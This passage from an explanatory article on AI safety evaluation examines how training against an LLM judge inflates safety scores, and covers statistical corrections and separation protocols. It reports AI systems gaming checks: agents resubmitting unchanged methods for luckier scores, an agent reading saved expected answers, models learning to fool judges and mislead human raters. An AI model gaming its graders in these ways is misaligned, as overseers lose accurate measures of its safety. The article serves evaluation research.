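| Persistence | about 100% | 72% |

Most of the safety gain persists in both directions, but the 84% combines two rather different figures. The difference may not be due to the measuring judge, because the training labels changed too.

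GPT-5 mini also scored the original models 0.4 points lower than Qwen 3 32B did. If Plaut had graded the original models with one judge and the trained models with the other, this difference in strictness would have looked like an effect of training.

Swapping the judges protects against mistakes that only one of them makes. However, both judges followed the same safety instructions, including a list of likely risks for each task, so both could miss a risk that wasn't on the list. The measuring judge, GPT-5 mini, was also connected to the training data. Five of the 27 setups were GPT-5 models, including GPT-5 mini itself, and both judges rated these five as the safest, so many of the preferred attempts in the safety data probably came from GPT-5 models. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 mini may favor models that learned from related models.

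Plaut doesn't report how each judge scored the models trained on its own labels, so the study can't show how much inflation the swap prevented. Grading the saved attempts again would be enough to find out.

### Keeping an audit out of the search

Developers can also protect a measure by not using it to make any decisions during training. In a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Chen and colleagues say which measures influenced their choices.

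Their system used five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix one safety failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The models being fixed had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the system calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

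The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scores zero, so agents couldn't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents and used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further, which they say makes it a validation set for that choice. They saved Petri for the final test. In this audit, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns, and a judge then scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. In the experiments on small models, Petri did not influence which method they selected.

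The top-ranked methods beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. In the Petri audits, the selected methods improved behavior for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is good evidence that the gains weren't limited to the benchmarks the agents had worked on. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran and scored the audits, is related to the Claude models that designed the methods. The rules forbade training on text written by Claude, which removes one way for the judge's preferences to reach the trained model.

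The paper also discloses a winner's curse in its comparison of the agents' methods with ideas from human researchers. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150, which makes it too high. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no method that involved cheating became a reported result.

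Separate experiments show that a method found by searching with only one measure can do poorly on related benchmarks. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a document or tool contains hidden instructions for the model. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they had worked on, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three teams each worked on one benchmark, and none of the winning methods meaningfully improved average results on the benchmarks its team hadn't seen. Refusing more often was an easy way to raise the score. On HarmBench, methods the system rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods it accepted. The benchmarks differ in their prompts as well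 as their graders, so these results can't show how much of the failure was due to the judge.

Even with several benchmarks, a better score didn't always mean a better audit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Position on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception (lower is safer) | Petri score, prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
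| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle. This resembles the reward-model experiments, where the training judge's score kept rising after the reference score stopped. But with only eight methods, other explanations are possible. The paper suggests that the models may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, may already have been near the limit for their size, or may have been improving too slowly to detect.

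### When the training judge gives the headline score

In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues used Petri scores to guide the search instead of saving Petri for the end. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve the behavior of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

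The 65% is the reported result, but it is also the score Sonnet 5 was optimizing, so some of it may come from luck or adaptation to the audit. Adaptation should be weaker than in reinforcement learning, because Sonnet 5 used the scores only to revise and choose data sets. The system also rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. Still, "nearly reaching" the released model's score is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models. Chen and colleagues call their work an early study and say it doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

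REFLECTOR used its judge more directly, both to reward safe responses in training and to measure the trained model's safety. The judge, HarmCLS, combines the HarmBench classifier with GPT-OSS-120B and counts a response as harmless only if both agree. The headline figure, the defense success rate, is the share of responses to harmful requests that HarmCLS counts as harmless. Ma and colleagues name only GPT-OSS-120B as the reward model when they describe the training settings, but even in that case the training and evaluation judges overlap.

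Requiring both judges to agree makes HarmCLS stricter, but it can still reward unhelpful behavior. For instance, it counts irrelevant output as a successful defense. The paper reports scores for math, knowledge and robustness, but not how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The model learned in two stages, which helps to show how much the reuse could matter. It first imitated examples of self-correction, with GPT-5 as the teacher, and only then went through reinforcement learning with the judge's scores. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

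| Test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect attacks (average of four) | 30.2% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| WildChat | 38.5% | 72.4% | 81.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 40.5% | 65.8% | 89.3% |

Indirect attacks hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or story. On these, 61 of the 64 points gained came before the judge supplied any reward, so reinforcement learning against it can't explain most of the improvement. The score on StrongREJECT, which doesn't use HarmCLS for scoring, rose another 23.5 points during reinforcement learning. This is the paper's best evidence that this second stage also made the model safer.

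Ma and colleagues also had other judges grade the saved responses. For indirect attacks, the defense success rate was 94.63% with GPT-OSS-120B (the training judge), 97.45% with GPT-OSS-20B, 98.26% with RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B and 99.15% with Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the headline figures are conservative because the training judge gave the lowest rate.

That is reasonable for the final score, but it doesn't show that the gain is conservative. A more lenient judge would probably have rated the original model as safer too, and the paper doesn't give the other judges' scores for that model. If the Llama judge had passed 60% of the original model's responses, for example, the gain by its scores would have been 39 points instead of 64.

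A check with Qwen2.5-32B, which is from outside the reward model's family, comes closer to measuring a change over time. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but scores seem to improve slightly under both judges between training steps 95 and 109, from 0.679 to 0.686 with the original judge and from 0.698 to 0.711 with Qwen2.5-32B. The check covers only 14 steps, so it is weak evidence of the gain over the whole run.

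The most informative comparison is the paper's test of sensitivity to the reward model. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with "Qwen-Guard" as the reward model, citing the Qwen3Guard report. The defense success rate was 89.4% on DRA, one of the indirect attacks, and 77.5% on WildChat. The paper's definition of the rate implies that HarmCLS produced these figures too. If so, they come from a judge that didn't supply the reward.

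| Points added by reinforcement learning | DRA | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B as reward model | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-Guard as reward model | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Separating the judges therefore lowered the measured gain by 2.9 points on DRA and 3.7 on WildChat. Some of that difference may be inflation from using the same judge for training and measurement, and some may arise because GPT-OSS-120B is a better teacher. Chance could also explain much of it, since each test has only about 500 prompts. Even if all of it were inflation, the model would still be far safer than the original by this measure, under which only 10% of the original's responses to DRA were harmless.

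## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Comparing several judges can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. People can find such mistakes by reading the responses, but nobody can read them all. Statistical methods can correct a judge's scores for many thousands of responses using a few hundred human labels. These methods need a calibration set, meaning responses that both people and the judge have labelled. They can work well if the calibration set comes from the model being measured, but can fail badly if it comes from an earlier version of that model.

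### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

Let t be the true share of responses that are unsafe. The judge flags some responses that really are unsafe and some safe ones by mistake, so

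judge's rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 13.5% of responses as unsafe. The corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. The raw rate was too high because false alarms among the many safe responses outnumbered the missed unsafe ones.

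The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If J is 0.2, a one-point error in the judge's rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The approximate variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judge's rate on n responses, s is its sensitivity, c is its specificity, and the calibration set contains m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses. Having the judge grade more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many responses people have labelled.

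Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated judgments of whether answers were correct. Their judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The method also worked on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, but those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

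A developer with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of a random sample that people label unsafe. Lee and colleagues derive when correcting the judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half of the responses are unsafe. With both at 95%, the correction helps only if the true unsafe rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, both must be about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

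### Prediction-powered inference

The other main method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and people label a random 500 of them. People find that 8% of the 500 are unsafe. The judge flags 5% of the same 500, but 6% of the other 9,500. The labelled sample therefore probably contains slightly fewer unsafe responses than the rest, and the estimate should be a little above 8%:

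estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in sample)

The original version of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, which gives 9% here. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the human ones, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will stay near 8%.

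This method allows for an inaccurate judge but assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being measured. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the method loses its guarantee when people label whichever responses are convenient.

When the labelled sample is a small part of the total, the judge makes each human label worth about 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. With very few labels, the method can do worse than human labels alone, so Arawjo's software does not report a result from fewer than 15.

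In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that when people label a random sample of the same outputs, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using fewer than 50 human labels each time. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to rule out much, while PPI++'s were 27 to 30 points wide.

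### Error rates from before and after training

In the invented example with 1,000 responses, dividing the reported 0.9% by the judge's sensitivity before training gave 1.0%, far below the true 7.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula reduces to this division when the judge's specificity is 100%, as it was here. With the judge's sensitivity after training, the same formula gives 0.9% / (9/79) = 7.9%.

The correction therefore works only with error rates measured on the trained model's own outputs. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. Before training, people rated 2 percentage points more of the responses unsafe than the judge did. With λ = 1 and those old labels, the method would add 2 points to the judge's 0.9% and give an estimate of 2.9%.

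The intervals make the old error rates look even more attractive. Suppose the judge grades 100,000 of the trained model's responses. The old error rates come from the 1,000 responses in the example, and people also label a random 500 of the new ones. If the sample matches the true rates, the results are roughly:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
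| Rogan–Gladen, new labels | 7.9% | 1.0% to 14.8% |
| New human labels alone | 7.9% | 5.5% to 10.3% |
| PPI++, new labels | 7.9% | 5.7% to 10.1% |

The narrowest interval is wrong. Rogan–Gladen with new labels gives a correct but very imprecise interval, because the sample contains about 40 unsafe responses and the judge catches only four or five of them. PPI++ is barely more precise than the human labels alone. Before training, ρ² was 0.88, so adding the judge's scores could make each human label as informative as about eight labels alone. After training, ρ² is 0.11, and each label is only as informative as about 1.1. Training against the judge has removed most of its value for measuring this model, even with a valid correction.

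A fixed judge's error rate can rise sharply as a model trains on its rewards. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school math problems, with rewards from fixed judges that couldn't see the answer key. A judge with 3 billion parameters at first accepted 27% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. After 100 to 150 training steps, it accepted 86%. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the figure rose from 16% to 47%. The model's accuracy on held-out problems didn't improve with either judge, but it also showed no clear gain with rewards from the answer key.

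Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. With that sensitivity, the Rogan–Gladen formula returns an accuracy above 100% whenever the judge accepts more than 80% of all answers. The smaller judge would do so if it accepted correct answers at least as often as wrong ones. A developer would recognize that an accuracy above 100% is impossible, but an unsafe rate of 1.0% looks plausible.

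Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less. But the experiment used small models and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the size of the change may differ in safety training with stronger judges.

### Which changes a correction can survive

Lee and colleagues present robustness as the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, half of the test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, but the other methods, including prediction-powered inference, did not. Rogan–Gladen was unaffected because sensitivity describes only the positive cases and specificity only the negative ones, so neither depends on how many of each there are.

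This correction would work if training had removed unsafe responses evenly, whether or not the judge caught them. In that case, 79 would remain and the judge would flag about 71 of them. Dividing 7.1% by the old sensitivity of 90% would correctly give 7.9%. But training against the judge mostly removed the responses it flagged. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires stable sensitivity and specificity, which differences in length or style could change. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. That would help only if someone had identified the feature that was misleading the judge.

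In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when two models share one calibration set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the judge Mistral Large decided whether their reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key gave the models' true accuracy. The shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
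|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same correction to both models made a wrong result much worse. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Calibrating separately for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval missed the true value.

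Fiedler derives the bias from using another model's error rates. If t is the true rate for the model being measured,

bias = [t × difference in sensitivity − (1 − t) × difference in specificity] / J

where J comes from the other model's calibration set. A model before and after training can be treated as two models. In the 1,000-response example, the bias is 0.079 × (0.114 − 0.90) / 0.90, or −6.9 points, which is exactly the gap between 7.9% and 1.0%.

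Sharing a correction between models can mislead even when the judge's error rates don't differ significantly between them. On math questions, the confidence interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses the judge's full numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It uses a labelled sample to estimate the expected reference score at each judge score, then averages these estimates over all the responses. On 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, its 95% intervals were ±1.5 points, compared with about ±13.5 for Rogan–Gladen. But when 30% or 70% of the labelled sample was positive, compared with 51% of the test set, its estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average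 error was below one point.

These papers seem to disagree mostly because they consider different changes between calibration and testing. Rogan–Gladen is better when only the share of positive cases has changed. The other methods are more precise when the labelled responses are a random sample of the ones being measured. Training against the judge tends to change the judge's mistakes, and none of these methods is reliable with labels collected before that change.

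Landesberg and Narayan show that a calibration can fail when it is reused for a different model setup, even if the prompts stay the same. They had five setups answer the same 4,961 prompts and reused the calibration from one setup for the other four. It worked for three of them. For the fourth, which was designed to give unhelpful answers, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

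They recommend labelling 50 to 200 outputs from each new model to check whether the corrected scores are right on average. If the check fails, the developer should recalibrate or not report an absolute score. A check of this size would be enough in the 1,000-response example. Among 200 random responses from the trained model, people should find about 16 unsafe ones, while a corrected rate of 1.0% implies two. However, the main experiment used GPT-5 for its reference labels and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Both are OpenAI models, so they may share mistakes that the check can't detect.

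### When reusing a model is reasonable

The practical case for reuse also depends on human labels. The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain writes in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025) that using the same model for both is "usually fine". The judge has a narrower job than the system it grades, often a single pass-or-fail question. Husain thinks the important test is whether the judge's verdicts match human labels on a held-out set, measured by the true positive and true negative rates. A different model takes time to set up and may be no better.

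This is good advice for a developer choosing a judge for an existing system. A judge from another company may share just as many mistakes with the system, and human labels test accuracy directly. Husain is also right to ask for both rates instead of overall accuracy. In the 1,000-response example, the judge's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% after training, even though it now missed most of the unsafe responses.

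Light use of a judge's feedback may not produce gains specific to that judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model revised 40 items over six rounds using one judge's comments. Scores on a fresh grading rose by 0.30 standard deviations. The experiment found no sign that the gains were specific to that judge, and ruled out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more. Six rounds of written comments optimize against a judge much less than thousands of reinforcement learning updates do.

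Husain's answer doesn't discuss training against the judge. After such training, the same test is still useful if people label new outputs from the trained model, including a random sample of those the judge passed. A held-out set from before training would show the old sensitivity of 90% however much the model had changed. Dietz argues that a judge needs new validation as search systems adapt to it, and the same applies here.

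The labels also need to be separate from any used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose tuning fitted it to a subset of 10 cases instead of to human judgment in general. This is another case of double dipping, this time in selecting the judge. The accuracy of calibrated scores may also depend on which model wrote the answers. Landesberg and Narayan found that when GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, its calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high compared with automated test results.

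A judge that passes Husain's test still needs a correction if the developer wants an accurate rate. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference between systems was highest when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". This is probably because a small but consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

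### Limits of human labels

Measuring rare harms takes many human labels. If people read 300 random responses and find nothing unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Measuring a judge's sensitivity to within 10 points either way can take about 100 unsafe responses, and if 1% of responses are unsafe, people would have to read about 10,000 to find them. Errors in estimating specificity also matter, because they shift the corrected unsafe rate by roughly the same amount. With 200 safe responses and a true specificity of 99%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 points, which is large compared with an unsafe rate of 1%.

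Developers can save effort by having people label mainly the responses that look suspicious. The developers then need to know each response's chance of being selected, so they can weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. If people read only the responses the judge flagged, they can find its false alarms but not the unsafe responses it missed.

Human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that any disagreements are already settled. If reasonable people disagree about whether a response is unsafe, there may be no single true rate to estimate. Every method here corrects the judge toward the human labels, so if the raters overlook 10% of unsafe responses, even a perfect correction will give an unsafe rate 10% below the true rate.

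Training can make a model's mistakes harder for human raters to catch. Wang cites earlier work, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which reinforcement learning made answers more convincing without making them more correct. Wang's example is a word problem in which every step is right except the last, where the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, and a tired rater might too. People therefore need to label new responses from the trained model, with enough time and expertise to check a response that reads well.

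## Study designs that keep training and measurement apart

Correcting an inflated score after training takes many human labels, and the corrected interval may still be too wide to be useful. Developers can avoid much of the inflation by deciding in advance which judges and prompts to keep out of training. The eight steps below form one complete protocol. Researchers have tried most of them separately, but none of the studies described so far followed all eight.

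| Step | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the measure | Picking whichever metric, cut-off or judge gives the best result | Less freedom to change the analysis |
| 2. Use separate judges for training, checkpoint choice and final measurement | Counting adaptation to the training judge as progress | Two more judges, and a good judge kept out of training |
| 3. Use separate prompts for the same three jobs | Memorized prompts and lucky checkpoints | Fewer prompts for each job |
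| 4. Limit and log queries to the measuring judge | Gradual adaptation through the developers' decisions | Less feedback during development |
| 5. Freeze the model | Changes in response to the final test | Newly found faults wait for the next version |
| 6. Grade it once | Reporting the luckiest of several attempts | An unlucky result stands |
| 7. Have people label a sample, including outputs the judges passed | Mistakes that all the judges share | Expert time |
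| 8. Report every judge's scores | Showing only the most flattering judge | A less tidy result |

### Before training

A useful claim specifies the kind of request, the judge, the cut-off and the smallest gain that would count as success. For example, a developer might predict that the unsafe rate on harmful requests will fall by at least 10 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than 2. Without the limit on refusals, a model that refused everything would succeed. The developer should also settle details that can change the result, such as whether Qwen3Guard runs in strict or loose mode. Writing down the claim gives little protection if the claim is vague, or if pilot runs have already shown which measure looks best.

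In this protocol, the training judge supplies the rewards, a separate checkpoint judge decides when to stop, and the measuring judge grades only the finished model. If the training judge also chose the checkpoint, it would tend to pick one it overrates, as the weak judge would have in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. The checkpoint judge can be expensive to run because it is used only occasionally, like the reference judge in the rubric dropout study by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also used that judge to compare dropout rates, so they would need another judge for the final score under this protocol.

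Developers can test a measuring judge before choosing it, using responses whose correct labels are known. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, tested judges on responses in which a model began with a refusal and then carried out the harmful request anyway. Llama Guard classified only 51% of these responses correctly, compared with 96% for HarmBench's own classifier. Even good training and measuring judges won't protect the result if they share mistakes or follow the same flawed rubric.

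The training and test prompts also need to differ in content. The Chinese safety benchmark by Yang and colleagues contains 8,877 disguised queries, but they all come from 538 base queries. If a developer divided the 8,877 at random, almost every test query would share its base query with queries in the training set. Dividing the base queries first avoids this.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 500 prompts, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final evaluation, which is enough to measure an unsafe rate of 10% only to within 5 or 6 percentage points. A safety study may need to reserve more.

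### From the first query to the final grade

Every score from the measuring judge can influence what the developers do next. Thresholdout mathematically limits how much information leaks this way, but a fixed number of queries and a log of them are easier to manage. Showing the developers only the overall unsafe rate also helps, because it reveals far less than the individual verdicts.

A log can't record what happens outside the system, so if the measuring judge is a public model, anyone on the team can query it without leaving a record. AI agents may also find results that people thought were out of reach. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent under test found saved results from earlier evaluations in its workspace and read the expected answers.

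Freezing the model means keeping its system prompt, filters and sampling settings unchanged, as well as its weights. It achieves little if the company later deploys a version with different settings. If the final test reveals a dangerous fault, the developers should repair it, but the score then applies to a model they no longer plan to release. They need to test the repaired version on fresh prompts, and probably with a new measuring judge if they used the old judge's verdicts to make the repair.

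The measuring judge should grade responses from the starting model and the frozen model in one batch, in random order, with no labels showing which model wrote them. Otherwise an update to the judge between the two gradings could look like an effect of training. Grading once means following one planned procedure, which can include averaging several verdicts per response. The plan should state which technical failures justify a rerun, because people look harder for faults after a disappointing score than after a good one.

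### Human labels and the final report

People should label a random sample of responses, including ones that every judge passed. They can also sample more heavily where the judge's safety score is most likely to be inflated. In the invented example with 1,000 responses, the judge passed 991 after training, and 70 of those (7%) were unsafe. Among the 171 prompts whose responses went from flagged to passed, 50 responses (29%) were unsafe. Sampling from this group would reveal the problem much faster, but it would miss the 20 unsafe responses that the judge had passed from the start. The developer therefore needs both samples, weighted to match each group's true share of all responses.

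*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach but uses a reference judge instead of people. It measures how often that judge finds reward hacking in responses that the training reward scores higher than the model's earlier ones.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response or how the judge scored it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's agreement with them (0.786 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.807). The judge was more lenient than the researchers on some kinds of response, so the paper uses its scores only to track changes over training. That is reasonable if the leniency stays constant, but a single agreement figure for all the steps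 can't show whether it does. Raters for Yang and colleagues' Chinese benchmark can also label unclear cases "disputed" instead of having to choose safe or unsafe.

The final report should give every judge's scores for both the starting model and the trained one. It should also give the human labels, the number of queries to the measuring judge and any known links between the judges. Regrading saved responses takes little work. REFLECTOR's extra judges, for example, could have graded the starting model too. Scores from many judges can still mislead if most of those judges are closely related to the training judge.

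### HarmBench's two classifiers

Many automated attacks try a prompt, use a classifier to check whether the response is harmful, and then revise the prompt. HarmBench reports that several earlier methods used the same classifier to guide the attack and to measure its success. It therefore provides a validation classifier for developing methods and a test classifier for evaluating them, and prohibits optimizing directly against the test classifier. It also splits the harmful behaviors into 100 for validation and 410 for testing.

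On responses labelled by people, the test classifier made 41 mistakes and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 in common. The team concluded that the classifiers were distinct enough to keep the test valid. That seems too optimistic. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), HarmBench's labelled set contains 596 responses. If the mistakes were independent, the expected overlap would be

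51 × 41 / 596 = 3.5 responses

The two classifiers share about seven times as many mistakes as chance would produce, which gives an error correlation of about 0.53. (The HarmBench paper also reports an agreement rate that implies about 68 mistakes by the validation classifier, but even then chance would produce fewer than five shared mistakes.) A likely reason is that the validation classifier learned from half of the test classifier's training data, which GPT-4 had labelled.

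If a method exploited all 51 of the validation classifier's mistakes equally, about half of its false gain would carry over to the test classifier, compared with all of it if one classifier did both jobs. The 51 mistakes include both missed harms and false alarms, but a defense benefits only from missed harms, so its fraction could be different.

The rule against optimizing on the test classifier is also hard to enforce because the classifier is public. ShallowDefend, for example, used the classifier to train one version of its model.

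### What later benchmarks do

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, relies more on secrecy. Developers can request its 12,000 practice prompts, but its 12,000 official prompts are confidential. MLCommons keeps further prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set and to watch for overfitting. It grades responses with a group of models but does not reveal which ones or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who knew this could use the same group to filter a model's responses and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model.

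Keeping the judge secret makes it harder to exploit, but also harder to check. MLCommons considered Llama Guard and WildGuard, among others, when it built its group of judge models. A developer who trained a model with Llama Guard can't find out whether a related model is now being used to grade it.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe two practice tests and an official one. The offline practice test uses an open-source evaluator, while the online one uses the same private evaluator as the official test. Developers may publish only official results, but they can still learn from the online test how the official evaluator grades their model. Without a limit on attempts, they could gradually adapt the model to that evaluator.

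Smaller studies often just keep the measuring judge out of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses a large Qwen model only for evaluation. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a study of AI tutoring plans, used three judges that were not part of its training reward, and set minimum levels of agreement with human raters on 100 pilot cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the plans in its data set, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the judges. The preference leakage experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a judge may favor models trained on text from a related model.

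### Swaps, panels and ensembles

A judge swap like Plaut's shows whether a result depends on which judge did which job, but it misses mistakes that both judges make. It also doubles the training. Because Plaut used two judges, the study needed 480 training configurations instead of 240. Each took about 20 GPU-hours, for a total of 400 GPU-days.

A panel corrects a mistake only if enough of its members avoid it. On the acrostics in Yang and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, none of the seven judges caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses. A majority vote needs four judges to catch the same response, so it could catch at most 7 × 14% / 4, or about 25%, however the judges' results overlapped. Flagging a response when any judge flags it would catch more, but it would also flag at least 69% of safe responses to the disguised queries, because PolyGuard alone flags that many.

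Developers can also use several reward models together during training, for example by averaging their scores, so that a trick has to fool more than one of them. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a paper that Yang and colleagues cite in their work on rubric dropout.

Training with an ensemble of judges may also make their remaining mistakes harder to detect. If a response earns a reward only when every judge passes it, the model can exploit only mistakes that all the judges make. An outside judge is probably more likely to share those mistakes than one peculiar to a single judge. Ensembles seem useful for training, but they make human labels more important when measuring the model afterwards.

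### Rules and outside evaluators

Researchers can measure some outcomes without a judge. To detect copyrighted text, HarmBench compares overlapping chunks of a response with chunks of the original work, allowing for small differences. For an AI agent, a program can check whether a protected file still exists or a payment went through.

Rules like these are unaffected by persuasive wording, which can greatly affect a language-model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case where the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. Software that searched for better prompts produced one that made the model begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. But simple rules can't determine whether medical advice is dangerous, and because they check only what somebody thought to specify, they would have given full marks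 to the agent that read the answer key.

An outside evaluator can enforce limits that a developer might be tempted to relax. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model in a secure computing environment that hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their prompts from Google. NIST, a US standards agency, has also started a voluntary program that tests AI models on hidden data in an isolated environment (NIST, 2026).

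Hidden prompts don't prevent judge reuse. An evaluator could unknowingly choose the same public classifier that the developer used for training, and the score would then be inflated even in a secure environment. Developers therefore need to tell evaluators which judges, rubrics and labels they used in training.

### When to retire a measuring judge

A judge meant only for measurement begins to guide training once developers use its results to plan the next version. An overall score reveals little about how the judge decides, so a judge that reports only that score may remain usable for several releases. If developers have read its individual verdicts and trained the model to avoid unfavorable ones, they should replace the judge before the next final test.

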